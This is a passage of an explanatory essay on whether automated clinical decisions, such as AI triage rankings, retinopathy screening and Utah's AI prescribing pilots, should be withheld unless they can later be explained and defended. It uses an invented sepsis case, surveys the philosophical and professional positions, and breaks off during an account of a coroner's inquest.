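# Should automated clinical decisions be withheld unless they can be explained and defended afterwards?

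## What does it mean to explain and defend an automated clinical decision afterwards?

An automated clinical decision is a decision about a patient's care that takes effect before any clinician has judged the case. Software already makes a few kinds of these decisions, most visibly in eye screening, and at least one American state is testing others. Some clinicians, philosophers and professional bodies support a withholding rule, under which nobody should make or act on such a decision unless someone could later explain it and defend it to the patient, a review panel or a court. Critics of the rule reply that good results are what justify a medical tool, that current explanations of AI systems are unreliable, and that patients suffer when hospitals hold back accurate decisions. People on both sides use "explain" to mean several different things, which an invented case can help show.

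A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with her daughter at 18:10, after two days of back pain and shivering. At a self-service kiosk she picks "back pain" as her main complaint and answers some questions, and the kiosk measures her vital signs: temperature 38.1 °C, pulse 108, breathing rate 22 a minute, blood pressure 104/62, oxygen saturation 95%. Version 4.2 of the hospital's triage software ranks her priority 4, on a scale from 1 (immediate treatment) to 5 (can wait longest). No nurse checks the ranking. Patients who look sicker keep arriving and go in ahead of her. At 22:30 she collapses in the waiting room. A kidney infection has led to sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. She dies in intensive care the next morning. Before the hospital bought the software, tests at two other hospitals had found that it missed fewer seriously ill patients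 than triage nurses did.

The patient's daughter will ask why nobody looked at her mother all evening, and whether a nurse would have done better. The hospital's questions are more urgent because the kiosk is still running. It needs to know whether the kiosk misread something and whether someone else in the waiting room is in the same position. A court, perhaps years later, will want to know whether anyone failed in a duty to the patient, whether earlier treatment would have saved her, and who is responsible for the delay.

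### Which systems decide without a clinician

Real emergency kiosks leave the final decision to a clinician. eConsult's product page *Urgent Care features* describes eTriage, a check-in system used in British emergency departments that automatically gives each patient an indicative priority from P1 to P5. When University Hospitals Birmingham (2024) announced the system for its four emergency departments, it described the score as provisional and said that a triage nurse would check it. The score is therefore an advisory output, meaning a prediction or recommendation that a clinician weighs before deciding. If the hospital removed the nurse's check, the same score from the same software would become an automated clinical decision. Whether a system's output is advice or a decision therefore depends on the hospital's workflow and can't be determined from the model alone.

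Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, is the clearest established case of automated clinical decision-making. On its product page, Digital Diagnostics describes *LumineticsCore* as the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared, through its route for new kinds of device, to make a diagnosis without physician input. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes in an ordinary clinic, and the software issues the diagnostic report. According to a 2026 overview in Retinal Physician, the trial behind the 2018 clearance covered 900 primary care patients, and the software correctly identified 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and 90.7% of those without it. Three such systems now have FDA clearance. In Europe, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European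 Union* reports 13 certified systems for autonomous or semi-autonomous detection as of October 2025.

Some clinical decisions are automated in one direction only. In the British studies that Retinal Physician describes, every eye image that the software marked as diseased went to a human grader, while staff rechecked only a portion of those it marked as clear (a random 10% in one evaluation). Positive results were therefore advisory, while the software alone decided most of the negative ones. In the triage case, too, the reassuring result is the dangerous one.

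Utah's experiments with prescribing are newer and have so far been less autonomous than people describe. In January 2026 the state let a company called Doctronic use an AI chatbot to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the chatbot an autonomous agent. But about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported the same at seven months, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, did so in October. Doctronic's renewals are therefore still advisory outputs, at least on paper, although one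 of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that doctors are in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". The renewals would become automated decisions in the second phase, when the company plans to check a 10% sample.

Another Utah pilot plans to move physician review from before a prescription is sent to afterwards. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has scored patients' acne from a face scan and chosen among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the app sends the prescription itself and a physician reviews it afterwards, so patient 101 will be the first to receive an automated clinical decision if the pilot keeps to that plan. Later, physicians will check at least 10% a month.

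### Four things "explaining" can mean

If the hospital promises the daughter an explanation, it could keep that promise in at least four ways, some of which she might find useless.

It could trace what happened. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which version of the software ran, on what data, what it output and what people then did. For the woman in the waiting room, a good log would show version 4.2, the answers she gave, the five vital signs, the priority 4, and that no member of staff opened her record before 22:30. Sometimes such a log is enough. If the pulse sensor had sent the software 78 when her pulse was 108, the reviewers would have found a cause without learning how the model works. Utah has built a little of this into the acne pilot. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), each record marks the prescription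 as AI-initiated and identifies the overseeing prescriber.

If the log is clean, the next question is what drove the output. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) uses this sense when it defines explainability as what lets a person reconstruct why an AI arrived at its prediction. How hard that is depends on the model. A person can directly follow an interpretable model's steps from input to output. If the kiosk had used a short scoring rule, with so many points for a fast pulse and so many for low blood pressure, a reviewer could redo the sum on paper. The kiosk in the invented case runs a black-box model, whose steps people cannot follow because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. This model is both a large neural network and a trade secret. For such a model the hospital can get only a post-hoc explanation, which a separate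 method or the model itself produces after the output exists. It might list "main complaint back pain" and "walked in unaided" as the factors that lowered her priority. The explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what in fact produced the output. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) warns that post-hoc methods are approximations and may rest on different features from those the model used.

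Within this sense, Amann and colleagues separate knowing how a system reaches its conclusions in general from knowing which features mattered for one patient. They compare this to laboratory tests, where the chemistry is understood but individual results cannot be explained. The maker of the triage software may be able to show that pulse and main complaint carry the most weight across all patients, but the daughter is asking which features mattered for her mother.

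A medical reason for a decision, by contrast, is a finding that a clinician can check against the patient and against medical knowledge. Abgrall and colleagues recount the case of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. Reporting this may describe the model accurately, but no doctor would offer the visit as a reason for treating or not treating anyone. A clinician can also give medical reasons without knowing how the model works. A senior nurse with no access to the software could read the woman's chart and say that fever, shivering, a fast pulse, fast breathing and back pain suggest a spreading kidney infection, and that priority 4 was wrong. Someone could also defend priority 4 on the grounds that back pain is common and seldom dangerous, and that the woman was on her feet with tolerable oxygen levels. A reviewer can test those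 reasons against the chart and find them weak, whether or not they had anything to do with how the model ranked her.

The hospital might also skip the ranking and justify its reliance on the system. Justification here means giving reasons why relying on a decision was right, which may or may not include how the model reached it. The hospital would cite validation, meaning tests of the system's accuracy or its effect on patients, ideally in the setting where staff will use it. Its strongest evidence would be the results from the two earlier hospitals. A competent reviewer would then ask whether those hospitals saw similar patients, whether they tested version 4.2 or an older one, and whether anyone had been counting misses since. Abgrall and colleagues list 27 things clinicians should know about an AI model before using it. Explainability is one of them, but most concern matters like these,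 including where the data came from, testing in real clinical settings, known weaknesses, and how to report errors.

A decision can therefore be explained without being defensible, and vice versa. If engineers proved that the words "back pain" outweighed all five vital signs, the ranking would be fully explained but would look worse than before. If nobody ever found out why the model chose priority 4, the hospital could still mount a serious defence of having relied on it, provided the software had been tested properly in that department and had halved the number of missed sepsis cases. Her death doesn't settle whether that reliance was defensible, since nurses also miss early sepsis.

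### Three strengths of the rule

Because "explain" has these different senses, the withholding rule is really several rules. Three versions matter most:

- **Strong form:** every automated clinical decision needs a faithful account of the model's reasoning.
- **Middle form:** every automated clinical decision needs medical reasons that a reviewer can test.
- **Weak form:** every automated clinical decision needs a full record of what happened and a validated system behind it.

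The labels reflect how hard each form of the requirement is for a black-box model to meet. Meeting a harder form does not guarantee meeting an easier one. For example, a faithful account of the priest's visit would meet the strong form but fail the middle one.

Under the strong form, the hospital should never have switched the kiosk on unless someone could show that post-hoc explanations of its rankings were faithful. This would be true even if the kiosk had been saving lives every week. The hospital could have used a short scoring rule instead.

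Under the middle form, the software would have had to list the findings that supported each priority, and hers did not fit priority 4 well. Someone checking the reasons at 18:10 might have sent her to a nurse. But the check might also have failed, because a system that writes fluent reasons could have written that back pain is common and that she was on her feet. How much the middle form protects patients depends on who tests the reasons and when.

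It's doubtful that the kiosk meets even the weak form of the rule, which is the least demanding. Its log is complete, but its validation comes from two other hospitals and perhaps from an earlier version, and a strict reading would require evidence from this department. So the kiosk could fail for reasons unrelated to its being a black box.

Writers on the subject do not fit neatly into these camps. Amann and colleagues conclude that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine, which sounds like the strong form, but they also hold that good performance is enough where explainability is impossible. Taken literally, that exempts the models the strong form would keep out. Abgrall and colleagues are nearer the weak form. They treat explainability as neither sufficient nor strictly indispensable for acceptance, and consider it alongside reliability,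 safety, fairness and the possibility of audit. Utah's approach is also nearer the weak form. Holland & Knight report that, to move to lighter supervision, Nolla's app must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and must never miss a case that called for immediate referral to a doctor. Neither benchmark concerns why the app picked a particular cream. When the state's AI office presented *Healthcare AI* to the medical licensing board, it also defended the Doctronic pilot by agreement rates, reporting that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another.

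Much of the dispute arises because people have different forms of the rule in mind. Showing that explanations of neural networks are often wrong weakens the case for the strong form but barely affects the weak one. A clinician who says that no hospital should run software it cannot audit is defending the weak form, which many of the rule's supposed opponents would accept. The hard disagreement is over the strong and middle forms, in cases where the system is well tested and the record is complete, but nobody can say why this patient got this answer.

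### Withholding a system and withholding one decision

"Withhold" is also ambiguous. It can mean keeping a whole system out of use. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board wanted this when they called for the state to halt the Doctronic programme. The American College of Physicians objected in similarly general terms to any proposal to let an AI system approve renewals without a physician's review and accountability at the time. Accountability here means the duty of an identifiable person or body to answer for a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. "Withhold" can also mean ruling out a class of decisions, as the state in effect did when it kept the programme going but took some drugs off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

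Withholding can also mean holding back a single decision while the system carries on with the rest. Some systems already do this. Nolla's app sends a patient to a physician when the AI's confidence is low, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. For a second Utah renewal pilot, run by Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce lists triggers that hand the case to a human clinician at once, including pregnancy, signs of mania, suicidal thoughts and a request from the patient. In a Thai study of retinopathy screening cited by Retinal Physician, the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality. None of these triggers depends on whether a decision would be hard to explain later, so a hospital that wanted to apply the withholding rule case by case would need a new kind of trigger.

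The form of the rule partly determines whether a hospital can withhold individual decisions or only the whole system. A hospital knows before the first patient arrives whether a model is interpretable, keeps a log and has been validated, so the strong and weak forms work mainly as conditions for buying and switching on a system. The middle form can be applied patient by patient. At the kiosk, that would have meant letting the software rank the patients with sprained ankles and calling a nurse for a feverish woman whose priority had no good medical reason behind it. Even with her ranking withheld, she would have waited just as she would at priority 4 until a nurse was free to see her.

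## Why withhold a decision that nobody could explain later?

Withholding the kiosk's ranking would not by itself have got the woman seen any sooner, so the withholding rule needs a justification other than speed. Its supporters offer four arguments: somebody must be able to answer for the decision, hospitals must be able to learn from their mistakes, some errors stay hidden until a person inspects the model, and institutions with power over people owe them reasons. Writers often treat these as one argument, but they imply different duties for the hospital, and some don't require anyone to know how the model works.

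### Someone has to answer for the decision

Holm (2023) defends the Explanation View in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*: clinicians have adequate grounds for using a black-box output only if they get a post-hoc explanation that lets them understand why the model produced it. The rival Validation View requires only that the system has passed the kind of tests medicine applies to drugs and devices.

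Holm starts from evidence-based medicine, which asks doctors to fit the best available research to a particular patient's circumstances and values. In shared decision-making, doctor and patient weigh the options together, so the doctor has to bring information the patient can use to weigh them. The doctor also answers for the quality of that information, which is hard to do without understanding it. In an example Holm borrows from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and the system's accuracy, but not why this treatment is likely to turn out better than the alternatives.

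Even a perfect prediction would not fully determine which treatment to choose because, as Holm points out, the choice also depends on what the patient cares about. A patient may refuse the option with the best odds because it would end an activity she values highly. A clinician who receives the system's output as advice can take this into account, but an automated decision won't reflect it unless someone built the patient's preferences in beforehand.

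All of this fits the breast cancer clinic much better than the waiting room. Holm limits the claim to decisions that doctor and patient share, and accepts that validated accuracy may be enough for some other decisions. Emergency departments don't consult patients about their place in the queue. A triage nurse would not have discussed with the woman whether she should be priority 3 or priority 4. So Holm's argument doesn't show that the hospital owed her an explanation of her ranking.

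A broader version of the argument concerns blame after someone is harmed. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine helps to cause a harm and it seems unfair to blame any person, because nobody could foresee or control what the machine did. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes how this gap can arise. The blame passes to the system because the decision-maker relied on it, and nobody may know why it went wrong because it is opaque. In the invented case, the nurses never saw the ranking, the managers who bought the software can't read it, and the engineers who built it didn't choose priority 4 for anyone.

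Buijsman notes that philosophers dispute whether responsibility is missing in such cases, and it doesn't seem to be here. Someone at the hospital decided to let the rankings stand without a nurse's check. That person can explain the choice, produce the test results behind it, and take the consequences if those results were inadequate. The argument assumes that if somebody must answer for a decision, somebody must know how the model reached it. Unless that assumption can be defended, answerability supports only the weak form of the rule, with the added requirement that a named person be responsible.

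For treatment choices, it supports the middle form, because the patient with breast cancer wants a medical reason that she can weigh. Holm's definition goes further and requires an account of why the model produced its output, though the account need not be perfectly faithful. Holm compares post-hoc explanations to the ideal gas law, which describes no real gas exactly but still helps people understand how gases behave. The strength of this comparison depends on how well the explanation methods have been tested. Physicists know where the gas law is inaccurate, and Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to reach that standard.

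### Explanations for the next patient

If the kiosk had ranked the woman correctly, she would have seen a doctor in time and had little use for an explanation of how the software did it. Some medical ethicists conclude that accuracy is a good enough reason to act on an output for today's patient, and that explanation matters mainly for future patients. They mean scientific explanation, an understanding of what causes what in the body, because that understanding allows medicine to improve. If the model had picked up some sign of early sepsis that nurses miss, finding out what it was could help patients in hospitals with no kiosk. The hospital could keep using the kiosk in the meantime. On this view, concern for future patients is a reason to do research, and as long as that research continues, it is no reason to withhold a decision.

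Buijsman does find a reason for caution, and argues for it on the critics' own terms. If results are what count, then a system's accuracy on the day a hospital switches it on is only part of the story. Results over the following years also depend on how well people find and correct its mistakes. (Another part of Buijsman's case concerns people who trust advisory outputs too much or too little. It drops out when no clinician is involved.)

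Corrections can begin with a complaint. A good log is enough for a complaint about wrong data, but the daughter might accept every number in the record and still think the software gave too much weight to "back pain" and too little to a fever with shivering. Buijsman argues that people can't make this kind of objection properly unless they know what led to the decision. To get around this, Henin and Le Métayer propose letting people suggest a different dividing line between outcomes and testing it against the system's own. But with a black box, nobody is sure where the system's line runs, so it's hard to say what the alternative would change or why it would be better.

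Corrections can also begin with the organisation, which has to find out why a mistake happened and who can fix it. Sometimes the cause is obvious, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light because of its shape and colour. Buijsman thinks engineers could fix subtler errors more precisely if they knew the cause, but admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because they often have few options beyond retraining the model on more or different data. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have isolated parts of neural networks that produce particular behaviour. Changing those parts changes the behaviour, though not always as the researchers intended.

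A hospital learns about an automated system's failures by running it, recording what it does and following up the patients. If it withholds the system's decisions, it learns much less, although it could run the software silently alongside its nurses and compare their decisions. The learning argument therefore most clearly supports the weak form, which requires hospitals to keep logs, follow patients up and give people a way to complain. It also gives some support to the middle form, because people who complain need reasons they can dispute.

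Buijsman doesn't support a ban on opaque systems either. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results, even after accounting for how hard it is to correct, then results give no reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain. But Buijsman expects this to be rare where people must either follow an output or actively overrule it, and recommends avoiding arrangements in which the output is more or less the decision. Opaque AI could instead support people who can still explain the decision without referring to the AI. Buijsman would avoid an arrangement like the kiosk, whose output is the decision.

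### Errors that show only on inspection

The best-known evidence for looking inside a model comes from an American project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The project's researchers also trained a less accurate system that learned readable rules from the data. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had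 a lower risk of dying.

The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Sending them home because a model classed them as low-risk would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

The researchers never found the asthma rule in the neural networks, but they reasoned that the networks must have learned it because the rule-based system had. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma information. But they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns that they hadn't found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might treat pregnancy as protective. So the team chose logistic regression for use with patients. It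 had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

The usual accuracy test would probably have missed the problem. Researchers typically test a model on records held back from training, and in those records too the asthmatic patients had gone to intensive care and survived. The networks would have scored well on the same patients they would have put at risk. A trial that followed patients could have exposed the error, but only by sending some asthmatic patients home first. Of all the evidence for the withholding rule, this case is the hardest to rebut with good test results.

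Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 factors. They used an interpretable model that adds up a separate risk curve for each factor and a few combined effects for pairs of factors. Asthma again looked protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The earlier team hadn't recognised these two as problems, and Caruana and colleagues suspected they had the same cause as the asthma result. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, which led them to notice that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had coded every patient in that range as zero, for normal.

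The readable model was no less accurate than random forests, a black-box method (its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846). *GAM Changer* (2021), which studied the same patients, found that odd patterns in how risk changed with age also existed in black-box models, where they were harder to detect. In a talk, Caruana (2017) described an imaginary model with a million patients' data and an AUC of 0.95, and said that a human expert "MUST be able to understand and edit" it before anyone uses it.

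That advice is easiest to follow when the inputs are a few dozen named factors, as they might be at a triage kiosk. It is harder to follow with an eye photograph, because the inputs are pixels and a risk curve for one pixel would mean nothing to a doctor.

Models built to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays went wrong in a different way. Developers often took the images of infected patients from one set of hospitals and the other images from elsewhere. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed that such models relied on shortcuts, such as text markers and the patient's position, that indicated where an image came from. Methods that highlight the influential parts of an image helped to reveal these shortcuts. The models also did much worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data, which was a plainer sign of trouble.

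Outside testing can catch errors of this kind without anyone knowing how the model works. A report by a council of the American Medical Association (AMA), printed in the AMA's *Reference Committee E* (2025) handbook, gives another example. The records company Epic sold hospitals a proprietary black-box model for detecting sepsis. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

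Inspection is also limited, because it catches only what an expert can recognise as wrong. The asthma rule was unusually easy to recognise. The pneumonia models also showed a jump in risk at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues couldn't say whether it was an artefact or a sign that doctors treated the very old differently. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers smoothed out the jump and deleted the effect of asthma. They called the asthma edit conservative, since the model arguably should rate asthmatic patients as higher risk than others. They also said that only further causal research could establish the true effect of age. Each such edit replaces a pattern in the data with an expert's belief, and sometimes the pattern will be a real effect that experts didn't know about.

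Even so, hidden errors make a good case for the strong form when a hospital is choosing a system. Suppose that triage nurses had always rushed shivering patients through, and that most of those patients had recovered. A model trained on how patients fared might learn that shivering was a good sign, and it would still do well in tests at other hospitals where nurses did the same. Anyone could spot that mistake in a short scoring rule. To check the kiosk's network, the hospital or the maker could train a readable model on the same records, much as the 1990s team did, but it couldn't be sure that the network hadn't learned something the readable model didn't show. In any case, the inspection has to come before the first patient arrives, because an explanation available only afterwards would not have helped the woman in the waiting room.

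### What institutions owe the people they rank

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's case for explanation is more political than medical. In a 2021 article, Maclure applied John Rawls's idea of public reason, which is that those who exercise power over others should justify it with reasons the others could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. Because health is a vital interest, patients have a claim to reasons for the decisions that affect it, in a form that people can examine and dispute.

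Maclure argues that it is fair to ask more of software than of doctors, even though doctors' minds are black boxes too, because doctors share the burden of justification with the institutions they work in. Reviews, appeals and court hearings bring out reasons, test them and fill the gaps that one person leaves. Maclure sees no equivalent for a neural network, and concludes that the law should oblige organisations to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

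Buijsman surveys philosophers with related views. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for themselves, both when planning around a system's rules and when trying to get its mistakes corrected. Lazar argues that AI systems create and intensify power over people, and that without explanations this power isn't democratically legitimate, however good the results.

Maclure's critics reply that public reason has never required anyone to know how a treatment works. Doctors have long prescribed lithium without understanding precisely how it helps. Citizens can demand a good reason for allowing a treatment and an opportunity to challenge it, and existing institutions can provide both. Ethics boards review trials, regulators assess safety and effectiveness, and public health systems decide what to offer. Where these checks are too lax, the critics would require stronger evidence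 before approval and regular outside audits afterwards. They see no reason to withhold a tool that passes these checks, at least where the risks are low.

This is a good answer to a question about the system. A regulator could tell the daughter why it let hospitals use the kiosk, but not why the kiosk put other patients ahead of her mother. Buijsman raises the same difficulty with proposals to publish a system's goals, performance and biases in place of explanations. Such information helps people object to the system as a whole, but a system that is acceptable overall can still make a mistake about one person.

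A missing explanation matters more when software orders a queue of patients than when it makes a diagnosis. A diagnosis is right or wrong however the software reached it, whereas the right order for a queue depends partly on what people have decided should count, such as urgency, likely benefit or time already spent waiting. Jon Rueda and colleagues made a related argument about liver transplants in 2022. They accepted that accurate predictions help a health service get the most benefit from scarce organs, but argued that allocating organs by an unexplainable algorithm is procedurally unfair because it undermines accountability, transparency and the effort to avoid bias. The point about bias is the most doubtful. As Buijsman reports, Krishnan holds that people can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes, without an explainable model.

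An emergency department rations doctors' time much as a transplant service rations livers. Patients who wait while others go ahead have a claim to know that the ranking followed urgency and not, say, how fluently they described their pain. The hospital could meet part of that claim by publishing results for different groups. To meet the rest, it would need to explain each patient's ranking in a way that was both faithful to the model and medically sensible, because a plausible reason that played no part in the ranking would mislead the patient. So the fairness argument, if it succeeds, supports the strong and middle forms together.

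This argument faces a challenge if the opaque ranking saves more lives than any ranking that people can explain. A person who doesn't yet know her place in the queue would then have an excellent reason to accept the opaque ranking, and public reason is about what people could reasonably accept. Maclure's supporters would have to say that she could reasonably turn down a better chance of survival in order to be given reasons for the decision. Some people might make that choice when the decision is about a place on a transplant list, but it's harder to believe that someone with early sepsis would.

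### Who holds the rule in practice

In June 2025 the AMA adopted a policy close to the withholding rule. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that delegates agreed clinical AI tools should normally be explainable and backed by evidence that they are safe and effective. Exceptions should be rare and justified, and they also require safety and efficacy data. Under the policy, a tool counts as explainable only if a qualified human can interpret and act on its explanation of how it reached its output. Independent bodies, such as regulators or specialty societies, should judge this, because the developer's word isn't enough. Explainability doesn't replace other evidence, such as randomised trials, and concerns about intellectual property should not outweigh the need for explanation.

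The council report behind the policy expresses more doubt than the policy itself. The council's main concern is the doctor's autonomy. According to the AMA's summary, an unexplained algorithm removes the clinician's training and expertise from the decision. The council imagined a tool that advises on antibiotics. If it outputs only "do not treat", the doctor may feel pressured to comply and will struggle to tell the patient why. If it also lists the comparison patients and risks it used, the doctor can notice what is missing and give the advice less weight.

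But the council also observed that nobody fully understands how acetaminophen relieves pain, and that AI may never be truly explainable. It warned that a strict explainability requirement could exclude tools that pick up patterns medicine can't yet explain. One research model, for instance, detected type 2 diabetes with over 70% accuracy from recordings of people speaking 11 words.

The council had proposed that exceptions be rare, and the delegates added that they must be justified. The adopted policy is still a default that allows exceptions. The default is demanding because it requires both an account of how the tool reached its output and evidence that the tool works. An exception requires only a justification and that evidence, which is close to the weak form without the log. The hospital in the invented case could seek an exception based on the tests at two other hospitals. Many existing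 products fall short of the default. The council cited a study of 104 FDA-cleared tools for interpreting medical images, fewer than half of which explained their output.

Radiology Business' *ACR pushes for better explainability of how AI algorithms work* (2025) reports that the American College of Radiology also wants more transparency about how imaging algorithms work. At the AMA's 2025 meeting, the college backed a separate resolution calling for a framework to convey the medical evidence behind AI tools.

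In 2026 the AMA addressed automated decisions more directly. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that delegates told the AMA to press for laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous clinical tools. The laws would require such tools to work with a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and to have auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy. The AMA's principle is that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. The kiosk would not meet these requirements even if every ranking came with a perfect explanation, because no treating physician directs it.

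Some of the AMA's most detailed demands for explanation concern insurers. Henry reports that when a health plan uses AI in refusing to cover a patient's care, the AMA wants the plan to give the doctor and the patient the specific clinical logic, the evidence sources and the tool's version history.

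## What does a clinical review need to know after an automated decision causes harm?

A version history is also one of the first things the hospital would need after the woman's death. The kiosk is still ranking patients, and if its maker updates the software overnight, the hospital may lose the version that ranked her. Several groups will examine the case over the following months or years, and many of their questions will have little to do with how the model arrived at priority 4.

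### How medicine examines its own failures

The first discussion would probably take place at a morbidity and mortality conference, a regular meeting where clinicians discuss cases that went badly in order to teach and to improve care. These meetings have often turned into a search for someone to blame, so some departments now open them with ground rules against it. An emergency doctor might present the woman's chart and ask colleagues what early sepsis looks like in someone who can still walk.

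A root cause analysis is more formal. A small team puts the events in order and works out what made each one possible, looking at equipment, staffing and the organisation of work as well as individual mistakes. The aim is to fix the system, but Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigators are human too* that most recommendations after serious incidents target the behaviour of individuals, through reminders, rewritten policies and retraining. Those measures would be little use here, because the nurse they would target never saw the patient.

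National investigators, such as England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), look for risks that many hospitals share. HSSIB doesn't assign blame or liability. It recently looked at hospital prescribing software and found that safety lessons often spread through informal networks and may not reach every hospital (*NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks*). If lessons about the kiosk spread the same way, another hospital could keep running version 4.2 for months.

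In England and Wales, a coroner must investigate a death that may be unnatural or whose cause is unknown, and this can lead to a public hearing called an inquest. JMW's *Understanding Hospital Inquests*, a guide by solicitors, explains that an inquest establishes who died, where, when and how. It doesn't decide whether the hospital was negligent or apportion blame as a civil court would.

A coroner can still make a finding that sounds like blame. *Neglect Findings At Inquests* (2026), by the British law firm Weightmans, defines neglect narrowly as a gross failure to provide basic care to someone who depended on others for it, with a clear causal link to the death. In the woman's case, the argument would be about whether leaving someone with a fever and a fast pulse unseen for more than four hours was a gross failure, which the coroner could decide without knowing anything about neural networks.

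Coroners who see a risk of further deaths must also send a "prevention of future deaths" report to whoever could reduce that risk, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. Coroners issued 647 of these reports in 2025, according to Weightmans' *Coroners Are Judges, Not Regulators* (2026), but they cannot enforce the changes they ask for.

### Taking the triage case step by step

Reviewers of the woman's case would face roughly the same questions in any forum and could answer some of them from a log on the first morning.

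| Question | What reviewers need | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Which version ran? | Log | Version 4.2 |
| What data did it receive? | Log, checked against the sensors | "Back pain", her other answers and five vital signs |
| What did it output? | Log | Priority 4 |
| What did staff see and do? | Log and interviews | Nobody opened her record before 22:30 |
| Would it rank her the same way again? | Preserved model, run again | Not yet known |
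| What would have changed the ranking? | Preserved model, run with altered data | Not yet known |
| How had it performed on similar patients? | Earlier patients' records and outcomes | Not known for this department |
| Why did it treat her data as it did? | An account of the model's reasoning | Not known |

Reviewers need to interview staff because a log shows only that nobody opened the record, not whether the nurses were too busy or had been told the kiosk would alert them to anything serious. Reviewers would also want the minutes of the meeting at which the hospital decided to do without a nurse's check.

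Reviewers can use the preserved model to test what affected the decision. Suppose they load version 4.2 onto a separate computer, enter the woman's data and get priority 4 again. They then change one item at a time. When they change her main complaint to "fever", she moves up to priority 2. When they restore "back pain" and raise her pulse from 108 to 128, she stays at 4. This shows that her choice on the complaint menu mattered more than a large change in her pulse, and the reviewers can establish this without looking inside the network or trusting an explanation it generated. They could also make the same complaint change for every patient from the past year and list those whose priority jumps. This would help the hospital with its most urgent task, identifying who else is in danger.

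Tests like these find only the patterns reviewers think to test for, and may miss one that depends on three or four items together. They also can't show where a pattern came from. The network may have learned it from records in which most people with back pain went home, or the maker may have deliberately given the main complaint extra influence. The maker would need to know which before repairing the model properly, but the hospital could act sooner by letting patients choose more than one complaint or by sending everyone with a fever to a nurse.

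A hospital may find it harder than expected to establish how well the software performs on similar patients. Suppose 400 people with a fever and a fast pulse used the kiosk last year. Twelve of them had sepsis, and the software ranked 3 of those 12 as able to wait. The year before, nurses made the same mistake with 5 of 11 patients with sepsis. With numbers this small, the software's lower error rate could easily be due to chance. Reviewers would need to pool results from several hospitals, all of which would need to have recorded which version of the software they were running.

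For the hospital's immediate purposes, a good log and a working copy of the model cover most of what the review needs. This goes a little beyond the weak form of the withholding rule, which doesn't require a runnable model, but falls well short of the strong form. An account of the model's reasoning would matter most to the maker, who has to repair the software, and to the daughter, who wants to know why.

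### Inquests into triage systems with readable rules

Coroners have examined deaths involving triage software that follows written rules and contains no AI. These cases give some idea of how much an interpretable model would help.

Theo Tuikubulau was three when he died of sepsis on 8 July 2022. In the days before, his mother had called both 999, the British emergency number, and 111, the number for urgent medical advice. The two services in Devon used different triage systems, MPDS and NHS Pathways. In *Theo Tuikubulau*, the assistant coroner, Wiltshire (2026), recounts that the boy's mother said his lips had turned "a little blue" and he was fighting for every breath. MPDS gave this description the highest ambulance priority, category 1, while NHS Pathways gave it category 2.

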